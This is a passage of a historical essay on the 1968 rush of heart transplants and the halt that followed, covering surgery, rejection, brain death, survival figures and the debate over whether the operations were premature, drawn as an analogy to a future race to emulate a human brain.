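# The 1968 rush of heart transplants, the halt that followed, and what they suggest about a race to emulate a human brain

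## Background: heart transplants, rejection and brain emulation

A heart transplant replaces a person's failing heart with the heart of someone who has just died. The South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human transplant on 3 December 1967, at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. His patient, 54-year-old Louis Washkansky, lived for another 18 days. In the rush that followed, dozens of surgical teams copied the operation before the end of 1968. Most of their patients died within months, and in the halt that began in 1969 the operation nearly disappeared. It came back in the 1980s and is now routine.

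The 1968 rush of heart transplants may hold a lesson for brain emulation, a technology nobody has built yet. A brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. If several groups came close to running the first human emulation, they might or might not behave as the surgeons did. To judge which is more likely, we need to know what the surgeons could and could not do in 1968.

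### The operation

Surgeons transplant a heart when a patient has advanced heart failure, which means the heart can no longer pump enough blood to keep the patient alive and no other treatment will help. Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*, still rank transplantation as the best treatment and report more than 5,000 operations a year worldwide.

The early patients were very ill. Richard Lower, a surgeon at the Medical College of Virginia, operated on four people between May and October 1968. Two had suffered several heart attacks, and the other two had heart muscle failure that doctors could not explain. In *Laboratory and Clinical Studies of Cardiac Transplantation*, Lower, Kemp and colleagues (1969) judged that none of the four had any other hope of recovery. At Stanford University, where Lower had earlier worked on the technique with the surgeon Norman Shumway,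 candidates for whom no donor turned up lived four weeks on average and twelve at most.

The heart has two thin-walled chambers, the atria, which receive blood from the veins, and two muscular ones, the ventricles, which pump it out. It usually has eight large vessels. Six are veins that bring blood in, two from the body and four from the lungs. The other two are arteries that carry blood out, the pulmonary artery to the lungs and the aorta to the rest of the body. Sewing all eight to the donor heart one at a time would be slow, and the donor heart has no blood supply while the surgeon sews.

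The standard operation needs four joins instead of eight because the surgeon keeps part of the old heart. After connecting the patient to a heart-lung machine, which adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it round the body, the surgeon cuts out the old heart but leaves the back walls of both atria in place, with all six veins still attached. The surgeon sews the donor's atria to these two cuffs, with one seam each, and joins the aorta and the pulmonary artery just above the heart's outlet valves. Stolf (2017), in *History of Heart Transplantation*, credits the left cuff to a team at the University of Maryland and the right to surgeons at Guy's Hospital in London, both in 1959, and credits Shumway's group with combining the two into a standard procedure. Lower's team kept the donor heart in salt water at 8 to 10 °C, which protected the muscle for the 60 to 90 minutes that it went without blood.

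*Solid organ transplantation* (Turka, 2024) describes organ transplantation as "surgically possible before it could be medically successful". Transplanting a heart was not especially hard for a team that already did open-heart surgery. "You just have to sew," the surgeon Åke Senning told an interviewer after the first Swiss transplant, in April 1969. Lower's cases support this view of the surgery. Each donor heart had been failing in the donor's body, yet it supported the recipient's circulation as soon as blood flowed through it again. All four patients recovered strikingly well at first, but three died within three weeks because their immune systems had destroyed the new heart.

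### Rejection and the drugs against it

The immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign cells by the proteins on their surfaces, and a heart from anyone but an identical twin carries foreign proteins.

Acute rejection is an immune attack on the transplanted organ that typically occurs within weeks or months of the transplant and can kill quickly. The patient gains weight and retains fluid as the right side of the heart begins to fail. In 1968, the best early warning was that the main spike shrank on the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, so doctors had to take a trace at least once a day for the first few months. Fever and a general feeling of illness were of little use as signs because infection also causes them.

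Laboratories could test in advance how well a donor's tissue matched a recipient's, but the tests missed some incompatibilities. Lower's first patient had an excellent match and died of acute rejection after a week. His second patient, who also had an excellent match, had three episodes of rejection, recovered from each when the doctors raised his drug doses, and was well ten months after the operation.

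Chronic rejection is slower, destroying the new heart over months or years. The lining of the coronary arteries, which feed the heart muscle, thickens in patches until too little blood gets through. Lower and colleagues presumed that antibodies damaged the lining, that platelets stuck to the damaged spots and that the resulting clots turned into permanent tissue. Doctors had almost no way to detect this, except perhaps by X-ray imaging of the arteries. *Cardiac transplantation in man* (1973), a review of three years' experience with the operation, reported that patients who left hospital returned to normal activities, but that chronic rejection seemed to limit how long they lived. Philip Blaiberg, Barnard's second patient, is the best-known case. He went swimming on the first anniversary of his operation, according to *Transplants*, an article in Time, and died 594 days after the operation.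 *Christiaan Barnard*, a biographical article on the surgeon, gives the cause of death as chronic rejection.

Against rejection, doctors use immunosuppression: drugs or other treatment that weaken the immune system to protect the graft. Barnard's hospital had three kinds of drug available in this period, which *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* calls "primitive":

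- Azathioprine interferes with the making of DNA, so that T cells, the white blood cells that lead the attack on a graft, cannot multiply.
- Steroids such as prednisone damp down immune reactions of nearly every sort.
- Antilymphocyte globulin consists of antibodies against human lymphocytes, the class of white blood cells that includes T cells. Laboratories obtained it from horses, and some patients soon developed antibodies against the horse protein, which took away much of its effect.

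Lower and colleagues reported a rough consensus by 1969 on heavy doses: as much azathioprine as the patient could tolerate, plus 200 mg of prednisone a day for the first two or three weeks, raised to 1,000 mg a day during a rejection crisis. About 70% of crises responded to this kind of treatment.

These drugs weaken the body's defence against bacteria as well as its attack on the transplanted heart. Doctors had to give enough to prevent rejection without leaving the patient open to a fatal pneumonia. When a patient had a fever, the doctor might not know whether rejection or infection was the cause, and treating rejection makes an infection worse. Washkansky received azathioprine, prednisone, actinomycin C and radiation aimed at the graft. Masarone and colleagues attribute his death to both bacterial pneumonia and acute rejection. Cyclosporine, which eased this trade-off, did not reach heart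 patients until 1980.

### Why the kidney was more forgiving

Most of what doctors knew in 1967 about immunosuppression in humans came from kidney transplants, and some of it did not apply to heart transplants. Long-standing kidney failure itself weakens the immune system. Heart patients had stronger immune defences before surgery, so they needed higher doses of immunosuppressants in the first weeks after it. Lower and colleagues admitted that they had not appreciated this at first.

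The bigger difference between kidney and heart transplants was that a kidney patient could survive a failed graft. Kidney transplants in the 1960s did badly too. With azathioprine and steroids, as many as 60% of kidney patients had an acute rejection in the first year, according to *A review of landmark studies on maintenance immunosuppressive regimens in kidney transplantation*. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that under 5% of grafts still worked after a year with high-dose steroids alone, and 30% once doctors added azathioprine. But a patient whose new kidney failed could go back to dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and perhaps have another transplant later.

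Nothing comparable existed for the heart, so a patient whose new heart failed in 1968 was almost certain to die. The heart-lung machine had been in use since 1953, when it supported a young patient for 26 minutes, but *Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support versus Organ Transplantation* explains that prolonged support harms the patient. The machine could therefore support a patient during an operation, but not through weeks of waiting for a second donor. The American surgeon Denton Cooley implanted the first total artificial heart only in April 1969, after the rush was over. According to Stolf, the patient spent three days on mechanical support, received a human heart, and died two days later.

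### When is a donor dead?

Unlike a kidney, which a living person can donate, a heart has to come from someone who is dead, but it must still be able to work. It deteriorates quickly without blood, so surgeons want one that is still beating or has only just stopped.

For most of history, the heart rarely kept beating for long after the brain stopped working, because breathing stopped and the heart followed within minutes. *Defining Death Anew* describes how mechanical ventilators made it possible in the 1960s to keep the heart and lungs going in a body whose brain no longer worked at all. American courts still took death to mean that the blood had stopped circulating, and in 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. On that view, a surgeon who removed a beating heart was killing the donor. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist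 Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls that people at the time asked whether removing the heart killed the donor.

Barnard avoided the problem by waiting for his donor's heart to stop. The donor was Denise Darvall, a young woman with a fatal head injury from a road accident. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, the team switched off her ventilator, waited until the electrocardiogram had shown no activity for five minutes, and had a state forensic pathologist pronounce her dead. The surgeons opened her chest only after that, and used a heart-lung machine to restore blood flow. In May 1968, a Brazilian team also waited for the donor's heart to stop. Lower's team in Virginia relied instead on the state of the brain, and left the judgement to an independent group of neurosurgeons and neurologists.

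In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by Henry Beecher, proposed a common standard in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*. The committee said this was needed because permanently comatose patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and because outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Under this standard, a patient in irreversible coma shows no response even to intense pain, makes no movement during an hour's observation, and makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. The patient has no reflexes, and the pupils stay wide in bright light. A flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) confirms the diagnosis where a hospital has the equipment. Doctors must first rule out extreme cold and drugs such as barbiturates, which can imitate the condition,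 and must repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later.

The 24-hour rule looked awkward for transplant surgeons, who often relied on accident victims as donors. Time reported that month that William Sweet, a neurosurgeon on the committee, had said a doctor might decide much sooner that there was no hope after a massive head wound. The committee was firmer on who should decide. It wanted at least two doctors to share the judgement, and the doctors who declared the death to have no part in any later transplant. They were also to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise, under the law at the time, they would be switching it off on a living person.

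This is the origin of the modern concept of brain death, in which the irreversible loss of all brain function is accepted as death even while a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Doctors in most of the world now use the concept, though De Georgia notes in *History of brain death as death* that many of the arguments about it remain unsettled. Truog points to one of them. The committee was confident that it could identify patients who would never wake up, but calling such patients dead requires a further step. Surgeons had already been transplanting hearts for eight months when the committee published.

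### Brain emulation

A computer can imitate a person without copying anything that goes on in that person's head. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a simulation, meaning a model that gives the right outputs by whatever means. An emulation gives the right outputs because it reproduces the causes that produce them in the brain, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write very much like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

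The usual plan for making an emulation begins with a dead brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Finally, programmers represent each neuron as a set of equations and run them all together. The equations contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each connection, and the map alone does not determine their values, so researchers also want recordings of neural activity in a living brain.

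No one has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Some projects sound closer to emulation than they are. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China with 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, but the team had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2 November 2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Such imaging does not pick out single neurons, so the model would not be an emulation in the sense used here. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human brain emulation was probably a few decades away.

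The comparison with 1968 raises two independent questions. The first is whether many groups would rush to emulate a human brain once it looked possible, as surgeons rushed to transplant hearts after Barnard. The second is whether they would stop if the first attempts went badly. The surgeons' failures were obvious because patients died, but a faulty emulation might still run and even talk, so its failure could be harder to recognize.

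## The operations of 1968 and the halt, with the numbers

### The competition before December 1967

In 1967, four surgeons were competing to transplant the first human heart. Shumway at Stanford, Lower in Richmond, Virginia, and Adrian Kantrowitz at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn had all spent years on animal experiments. The fourth, Barnard, was an outsider in the field. At one point that summer, according to an article in The Conversation, three of the four were hours from operating, and all three had to call it off. Time reported in December 1967 that surgeons at more than 20 medical centres were ready to operate, and that some had been ready for years.

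Surgeons had to wait until a donor with a fatal injury and a healthy heart was in hospital just when a compatible recipient was about to die. James Hardy, a surgeon at the University of Mississippi, had seen the timing fail repeatedly. Three times he had a donor but no recipient, and twice a recipient but no donor. One of those two recipients unexpectedly got well enough to go home. The other was dying, and in January 1964 Hardy gave him a chimpanzee's heart, which kept up his blood pressure for about an hour.

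Kantrowitz had transplanted hearts in 411 dogs, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Man Behind America’s First Heart Transplant* (2017). He planned to operate on a newborn, so he sent telegrams to 500 American hospitals asking them to tell him of any infant born with almost no brain and unable to survive.

Barnard's preparation was shorter. He and his brother Marius practised the operation on dogs, but made little attempt to keep the animals alive afterwards because they mainly wanted to perfect the surgery. Barnard then spent three months in Richmond, where the kidney surgeon David Hume taught him to use immunosuppression and he got more practice with hearts in Lower's laboratory. Back in Cape Town he performed one kidney transplant, and the patient lived for 20 years. According to *Christiaan Barnard*, he also had a legal advantage, because in South Africa a patient was considered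 dead once a doctor declared it.

About a month before Washkansky's transplant, Barnard came within moments of giving him the heart of a black man. The doctors at Groote Schuur wanted a white donor and a white recipient because they feared that critics of apartheid would accuse them of experimenting on the non-white population. A medical problem with the donor gave them a reason to cancel.

### The first five operations

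When Barnard operated on 3 December, his two main assistants had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog. He told the hospital's superintendent and his own head of department about the operation only when it was over. Washkansky improved for nearly two weeks, until patches appeared on his chest X-rays. He had pneumonia, but the team took the patches for an effect of rejection and increased the immunosuppression, which made the pneumonia worse. The pathologist who examined the body found no fault in the stitching and no rejection in the heart, which is some evidence against accounts that give rejection as a second cause of death.

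On 6 December, Kantrowitz operated on a boy less than three weeks old who had a heart valve so narrow that hardly any blood could reach his lungs. Heart-lung machines were impractical for a baby that small, so the team cooled him in a water bath to 15 °C and worked while his circulation was stopped. The new heart beat normally for six and a half hours and then failed. Kantrowitz told reporters that the operation was an "unequivocal failure" and that he did not know why.

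Barnard operated on Blaiberg, a dentist, on 2 January 1968. Blaiberg was the first heart recipient to leave hospital, on the 74th day after surgery. He survived hepatitis and pneumonia, and lived for 594 days after the operation.

Many people had expected Shumway to be first. He performed his first human transplant on 6 January. The patient, 54-year-old Mike Kasperak, already had a badly congested liver. He had three more operations, for problems including bleeding in the gut and gallbladder disease, and died 15 days after the transplant. On 9 January, Kantrowitz tried again with a 57-year-old man, who lived for ten hours.

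On 27 January, Michael De Bakey, a prominent heart surgeon in Houston, noted in *Human cardiac transplantation* (De Bakey, 1968) that Blaiberg was the only one of the five patients still alive. The spread of the operation then nearly stopped. P. K. Sen performed the sixth transplant in Bombay on 16 February, and his patient died within about three hours. The next transplant with a clear date came ten weeks later.

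### From ten operations to ninety-five

Blaiberg went home in the middle of March, and the rush began about six weeks later. *Evolution of heart transplantation since Barnard's first* gives the dates of the first transplants in several countries. Christian Cabrol operated on a 66-year-old man in Paris on 27 April, and the man lived for 53 hours. Donald Ross, a South African like Barnard, operated in London on 3 May. It was about the tenth heart transplant in the world, and the patient lived for 46 days.

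Cooley began in Houston in May. He had performed 22 transplants by the end of the year, more than anyone else, according to *Phenomenon of Demikhov* (Glyantsev, Shabunts and Chernenko, 2022), a history of the early operations in the Soviet Union and abroad. One of his patients lived with a donor heart for 202 days, received a second one in November, and died three days later. Lower began in Richmond, also in May. On 12 May, in Paris, Charles Dubost transplanted a heart into a Dominican priest, Father Boulogne, who lived for 17 months and went back to saying Mass.

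Euryclides de Jesus Zerbini transplanted a heart in São Paulo on 26 May. Colleagues had twice suggested the operation to him in earlier years, and both times he had thought it premature. Stolf (2026), in *Christiaan Neethling Barnard*, reports that the day after Barnard's operation, Zerbini began meeting with his team to prepare. Washkansky had then lived with his new heart for one day, too short a time for rejection to appear, so Zerbini had no new evidence about the main medical danger. He did know that a transplanted heart could take over a person's circulation, and that somebody had dared to try it.

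By July there were enough teams for Barnard to hold a conference in Cape Town, and 13 came. Canadian surgeons performed 14 transplants that year, several of them at the Montreal Heart Institute under Pierre Grondin. Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in Sapporo. His donor would count as brain-dead today, but Wada was accused of murder, and the authorities took several years to clear him. De Bakey's patients began to receive new hearts around the end of August. Alexander Vishnevsky attempted a transplant in the Soviet Union late in the year, but it failed. On 27 November a team in Marseille operated on a travelling salesman who was still alive 824 days later.

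On the first anniversary of Barnard's operation, Time counted 95 transplanted hearts. The first ten operations took five months, and the next 85 took seven. The timing suggests that surgeons were responding more to Blaiberg's recovery than to Washkansky's operation, although some of the delay must have come from preparing teams and waiting for donors.

### Why so many teams could start

Open-heart units already had the equipment and surgical skill for a transplant, and De Bakey wrote in early 1968 that scientific publications had fully described the method. Shumway's shortcut of leaving part of the old heart in place cut the operating time almost in half, and both Barnard and Kantrowitz used it.

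Surgeons who had practised on dogs also found people easier to operate on. Hardy told the second world symposium on heart transplants in 1969 that human blood vessels and heart walls are larger and tougher than those of dogs, and so easier to sew (*La transplantation cardiaque*, 1970). Anti-rejection drugs were available too, because kidney and liver surgeons had been using them. Cooley took his combination of three from the liver surgeon Thomas Starzl.

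Getting outside permission was not much of an obstacle. Hardy had cleared his 1964 operation with university officials, but Barnard went ahead without telling his own hospital. Donors were still scarce, though the publicity around Barnard probably helped. Within days of Barnard's first operation, Time predicted that more families would agree to donate a relative's heart, that more patients would accept one, and that surgeons who had not wanted the risk of being first would come forward.

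Patients were easy to persuade. Barnard offered Washkansky two days to think over the transplant, but he agreed in two minutes. Someone who expects to die within weeks has little reason to wait for the method to improve.

The first operation immediately brought fame and offers of money. Within hours, the hospital received an offer of a million dollars for a photograph of the donor heart going into Washkansky's chest. No such photograph existed, because nobody on the team had thought the occasion important enough. A newspaper offered 25,000 dollars for Barnard's used gloves. The prime minister of South Africa heard the news about half an hour after Barnard left the operating room, and within three weeks Barnard was on the covers of Time, Life and Newsweek. Most of this happened before anyone could know how long Washkansky would live. A surgeon who had missed the chance to be first in the world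 could still be first in his own country, which may be why so many countries had just one or two operations. The sources give dates and circumstances more often than motives, so it is hard to say how much fame mattered to any one surgeon.

Hospitals could also start transplanting hearts without much experience of heart surgery. Shumway complained that some were doing transplants even though he would hesitate to let anyone there close a simple hole in his own heart.

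### The halt

Surgeons were still taking up heart transplants at the start of 1969. Surgeons performed the first Polish one in Łódź on 4 January, the first German one in Munich on 13 February, and the first Swiss one in Zurich in April. The Munich patient lived for 27 hours. Hardy told the 1969 conference about a human-to-human transplant he had performed that January. The patient died of a brain haemorrhage on the seventh day. Hardy's account contradicts The Conversation's article, which says he gave up heart transplants for good after the chimpanzee operation.

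That conference met in Montreal from 6 to 8 June. The organizers invited the head of every team that had transplanted a heart by the beginning of the year, and every invited centre sent someone. By the time the proceedings appeared in 1970, the Canadian physician Yves Morin was writing about the episode in the past tense. In his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque*, he calls it curious that more than 40 teams took up something so difficult and risky at the same time, and then stopped at the same time, apparently for good.

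Blaiberg died in August 1969. Time reported that week that Barnard did not intend to slow down, but that other teams were waiting for better ways to control rejection. *Philip Blaiberg*, Christianity Today's comment on his death, reported that the rate of heart transplants had fallen from "an average of one a day to fewer than one a week".

The first half of that comparison is too high. Time's running tallies and the yearly totals in the table below come from different compilers, but together they give a rough monthly rate:

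- From December 1967 to early May 1968, surgeons performed about two transplants a month.
- From then until early December 1968, they performed about 12 a month.
- From January to late August 1969, the rate was about five a month.
- From September 1969 to the end of 1970, it was about one and a half.

The pace of transplants had already fallen by more than half before the Montreal conference, and it fell again after the summer of 1969. No single event in the chronology marks the slowdown.

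By 1970, only ten centres were still transplanting hearts, and one medical bulletin carried the question of what had happened to heart transplants. The main programmes that continued through the 1970s were Shumway's at Stanford, Lower's in Richmond, Barnard's in Cape Town and Cabrol's in Paris. In many countries the operation stopped for years. British surgeons performed six more after Ross's first and then none until 1979. Sen's second patient, in September 1968, lived for 14 hours, and India had no further heart transplant for 28 years. Japan had no more until 1999.

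Surgeons made a few new attempts during the halt. In Moscow, Gleb Solovyov's team practised on 60 dogs and pigs, about half of which died during surgery. In June 1971 the team opened a 26-year-old man's chest to replace three valves, found that the heart muscle was diseased, and transplanted a heart from a donor in the next room. The patient lived for seven hours. Soviet surgeons then stopped transplanting hearts as well.

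### Counting the operations and the survivors

Glyantsev and colleagues compiled totals for each year, as did Johan Brink and Joannis Hassoulas in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*. Brink and Hassoulas also tracked how many of each year's patients were alive after a month, a year and two years. The survivor columns below use their figures, except for the 1967 zeros, which come from the two cases described above.

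| Year | Operations: Glyantsev and colleagues | Operations: Brink and Hassoulas | Alive after 1 month | Alive after 1 year | Alive after 2 years | Teams and countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 2 | not included | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 teams, 2 countries |
| 1968 | 101 | 102 | 54 | 19 | 10 | at least 14 countries |
| 1969 | 47 | 48 | 28 | 7 | 6 | about 50 teams in 1968 and 1969 together |
| 1970 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 centres still active |
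| 1971 | 17 | not included | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 184 | 166 | 92 | 30 | 19 | 59 hospitals, 20 countries |

The figure of 50 teams comes from Medical Xpress (2017). Sources differ on how many countries had heart transplants in 1968. *Evolution of heart transplantation since Barnard’s first* gives 14. Glyantsev and colleagues list 20, but they include Poland, Germany and Switzerland, where the first operations took place in 1969. They also give 20 as the total for the whole period up to 1972, so 14 is probably closer. Fifty-four of the year's 101 operations took place in the United States.

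Other counts for 1968 are a little higher. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* gives 104, and the sociologist Renée Fox and her collaborator Judith Swazey give 105. Few of these sources explain what they counted, so not all the differences can be traced, but they could arise in several ways. A patient who received two hearts adds one to a count of patients but two to a count of operations. The two transplants of December 1967 are sometimes included with those of 1968. Some lists include animal hearts, such as a sheep's heart that Cooley put into a patient, or combined heart and lung transplants. These choices could easily change the total by four or five, but none of them changes the overall picture.

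The number of survivors depends heavily on the date of the count. In the first week of December 1968, Time found that almost exactly half of the 93 patients were alive. Blaiberg had survived longest, at eleven months, and all the other survivors had received their new hearts since May. Time warned that some operations were too recent to judge. In August 1969, 29 of 141 patients were alive, about a fifth. *Heart Transplants begin* (Buchstein, 2022) counts 23 survivors of 166 transplants at the end of 1970, or about one in seven.

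The share of living patients fell because surgeons had slowed down, not because the operation was getting more dangerous. About 53% of the 1968 patients lived for at least a month, compared with 58% of the 1969 patients. During the rush, each week added several new patients who had not yet had time to die of rejection or infection. Once few new patients were arriving, deaths among the earlier ones lowered the share still alive. New operations later raised the number of survivors. Glyantsev and colleagues report 29 survivors on 1 January 1972, six more than at the end of 1970, and 11 of the 29 had had their surgery less than a year before.

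This is also why accounts of 1968 can sound so different. Columbia's article says only ten of that year's patients survived, which matches the number in the table who lived for two years. It is therefore compatible with Time's finding that half the patients were alive in December 1968.

A fairer measure counts time from each patient's own operation. One-year survival is the estimated share of recipients alive a year after surgery. The estimate can include patients whose operation was less than a year ago because it divides the time after surgery into short intervals. For each interval, it uses the fraction of patients alive at the start who were still alive at the end, counting only those whose operation was long enough ago to cover the whole interval. Multiplying the fractions up to a given point gives the estimated share who survive to that point.

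John Bergan and Donald Kayhoe, who ran a new international transplant registry in Chicago, presented survival estimates at the Montreal conference. The estimates covered every case up to May 1969, including Hardy's chimpanzee heart. An estimated 85% of patients survived the first day and 75% the second, so about 88% of those who survived the first day also survived the next. The share alive was 58% after a week, 52% after four weeks, 31% after three months, 15% after six months and 7% after nine months.

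The early figures fit well with the table. The last one turned out to be much too low, since 19 of the 102 patients of 1968 lived for at least a year. The registry had very few patients to draw on for the ninth month, because only those who had surgery before September 1968 could have reached it by the end of May 1969. The table's figures have better support. Glyantsev and colleagues list by name the patients who lived for more than three months. Of those from 1968, 18 lived for a year and ten for two years, almost exactly what Brink and Hassoulas report. The ten who lived for two years all had surgery after 23 August.

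## The dispute of 1968: operate now or wait

Surgeons disagreed about heart transplants before the rush began. When a group met at O'Hare airport in Chicago on 28 December 1967, about half said they did not expect to transplant a human heart within the next year. De Bakey left the meeting thinking that careful selection of patients would limit each centre to fewer than six operations in that time. Cooley, who worked in the same city as De Bakey, performed 22 in 1968.

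The public argument was loudest between January and early April 1968. Surgeons had transplanted only six human hearts by then, and Blaiberg was the only recipient still alive. With so little evidence from patients, both sides argued from animal experiments, kidney transplants, and their views of what a doctor owes a dying patient.

### The case for operating

Barnard answered his critics in a talk to the American College of Cardiology in San Francisco, titled "Was Human Cardiac Transplantation Premature?" He said emphatically that it was not. As Time reported in March, he appealed to the Hippocratic principle that a doctor must do everything possible to save life, restore health, and at the very least relieve suffering. He conceded that he had not saved Washkansky's life, but Blaiberg could now shave himself and sit up to eat, neither of which he could do before the operation.

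Barnard developed the argument in a lecture in Malta in September 1969, a month after Blaiberg's death. He did not claim that a transplant was a cure. He said doctors could not completely prevent rejection, which would eventually destroy the new heart. He compared the operation to removing a cancerous lung or stomach. Surgeons cannot promise those patients a cure, but the operation may relieve their symptoms and perhaps prolong their lives, and nobody considers it unethical.

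Barnard would operate only if the patient's heart disease was incurable and in its last stage, and all other treatment had failed. One of his patients tried to kill himself the day before his transplant because he thought life was no longer worth living, but he later played tennis. Barnard argued that if a hospital had the equipment and skill to help such people, its doctors would be failing in their duty if they did not offer the operation.

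This is a strong argument if the patient has nothing to lose. But doctors could be wrong about who was dying, as Hardy had found when one of his candidates unexpectedly went home. A patient with a month to live could also lose that month on the operating table. And the lack of other treatments was not evidence that a transplant would work. Barnard replied by comparing his five patients' survival times with the 30 days he thought they would have lived otherwise, but the 30 days were also an estimate.

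Supporters also argued that surgeons could learn some things only by operating on people. De Bakey, who took a middle position in the dispute, explained why animal experiments could not settle the matter. Only about 20% of animals with transplanted hearts had survived for three months, but drugs against rejection had worked much better in people with new kidneys than in animals, and the same might be true of hearts. He pointed out that surgeons had gone ahead many times before when laboratory evidence could not give a final answer, including in the first successful removal of a lung and the first use of the heart-lung machine.

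The argument shows that someone has to operate on a first patient. It is less clear that this justifies operating on the hundredth, or that dozens of hospitals have to operate at once. Surgeons could learn more from a few carefully recorded operations than from many poorly recorded ones.

Some surgeons thought they already knew enough to go ahead. Cooley later recalled that his first results impressed him and encouraged him to build a very active programme. When transplant surgeons from around the world met in Manhattan later in 1968, he had seven living recipients, but all had received their hearts too recently to show how long the benefit would last. At the same meeting, the Minneapolis surgeon Richard Lillehei described three patients who had died after he gave them a new pancreas. Because they had died of infection and not of rejection, he concluded, according to Time, that "we know enough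 to justify going ahead". The distinction was not very reassuring, since controlling rejection could itself lead to fatal infections.

The dispute was also about who should decide. C. Walton Lillehei, a well-known heart surgeon in New York who had taught Barnard in Minnesota, wanted to leave decisions to the people doing the work. He dismissed the opposition as "self-appointed critics who are better versed in the art of criticism" than in the subject, and suggested that many of them were frustrated by their own inability to create anything. That may have been fair to some of them, but two of the doctors who publicly expressed doubts in Boston that January ran heart surgery units themselves.

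### The case for waiting

At the San Francisco meeting, three cardiologists made the most drastic proposal, a moratorium of at least three months. They were Eliot Corday of Los Angeles, Simon Dack of New York, and George Burch of New Orleans, the college's new president. When someone asked Barnard whether he would observe it, he said, "No, I would not," and added that other surgeons could stop if they wanted to.

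A three-month moratorium would have been far too short to solve rejection, but it might have been long enough to see how Blaiberg fared and to agree on who should operate. Surgeons had most of that time anyway, in the lull between February and late April, and the rush still followed. This suggests that a moratorium would have changed little unless someone had used it to set conditions and had the power to enforce them.

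The Boston doctors made the medical case for waiting. The Harvard Crimson interviewed three of them in January 1968, after the first five operations. Robert Gross, the chief of heart surgery at Children's Hospital, thought surgeons had done enough work on taking a heart out and sewing another one in, but not enough on whether the body would tolerate it. He accepted that "there comes a point when you have to try it out on humans", but he would have liked more work on the immune reaction in dogs first. Gerald Austen, who held the equivalent post at Massachusetts General Hospital, said that some dogs had lived for months but the great majority had a lot of problems, and he would not call the results favourable.

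Gross and De Bakey both thought that animals were an imperfect guide to people and that surgeons would eventually have to operate without being certain. They disagreed about whether surgeons could still learn enough from laboratory work to make waiting worthwhile.

Later that year, when surgeons had already transplanted more than 40 hearts, the British immunologist Peter Medawar explained how bad the existing drugs were. His work on skin grafts in mice had laid the foundation for transplant surgery. The early drugs left patients open to serious illness from microbes that healthy people routinely carry. The leading teams had by then turned to antilymphocyte globulin, but patients apparently could never stop taking it, and some could tolerate it for only a few weeks or months. If a patient needed the drug for life but could not tolerate it that long, the treatment would eventually fail.

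Critics also thought that unprepared teams were operating, and some critics counted Barnard's among them. At a private meeting in Washington on 2 February, Julius Comroe, a heart and lung researcher from San Francisco, said that Barnard had lacked a proper team of immunologists. Robert Glaser, the dean of Stanford's medical school, said that Barnard had little appreciation of immunology and that his team had given Washkansky radiation "ineptly and in excess". *Creating the Institute of Medicine* (National Academies Press) reports both remarks. Glaser was hardly neutral, since Barnard's competitor Shumway worked at his school. But the post-mortem found no rejection in Washkansky's heart, which lends Glaser's complaint some support.

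Another worry was whether a dying person could weigh up an experiment freely. De Bakey warned surgeons against taking advantage, even unintentionally, of a desperately ill patient's readiness to agree to almost anything a doctor suggests. Washkansky had agreed in two minutes, though he may have chosen well and might have made the same choice after two days. But if nearly every patient in this position says yes, consent does little to restrain a surgeon who is too optimistic, so somebody else has to judge whether the offer is reasonable.

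Publicity made such judgements harder. Alexander Nadas, the head of cardiology at Children's Hospital and the third of the Boston doctors, feared that people would get "the false hope that they can buy a new heart from the heart bank". Money may have added to the pressure. The Spectator (1969) commented that such work was very expensive and depended considerably on private donations, which created a natural tendency to encourage public interest. It said that the patients had not suffered in vain, because doctors had learned a good deal from them, but that people would always debate whether surgeons had begun too early.

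Barnard attributed the uproar to people having thought of the heart as the seat of the emotions, and even of the soul, for thousands of years. He told his audience in Malta that the Bible mentions the heart 826 times and the kidneys only 27, and he thought this view of the heart had clouded the discussion of what is really a muscular pump. He was probably right about some of the public reaction, but his explanation is not a good answer to Gross or Austen, whose doubts were about the immune reaction.

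### The Board on Medicine's conditions

The Board on Medicine held the private meeting in February. The US National Academy of Sciences had set up this committee three months earlier to advise on health policy. Most of its 22 members were doctors at universities. Its chairman, Walsh McDermott, was a professor of medicine and public health who had run important trials of penicillin and other early antibiotics. One member had heard that the American Heart Association was about to issue a guideline on heart transplants, and he thought the Board was better suited to issue one.

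Another reason to act quickly was that the press had criticized the Board for doing nothing. McDermott reminded the members that "we are trying to establish an institution". He asked Glaser to write a draft, which was ready by 20 February, and collected the other members' opinions by telephone instead of waiting for the next meeting. National Academies Press dates the statement to 27 February, while *A History of the National Academy of Medicine* (Berkowitz, Schultz and DeStefano, 2023) dates it to 28 February.

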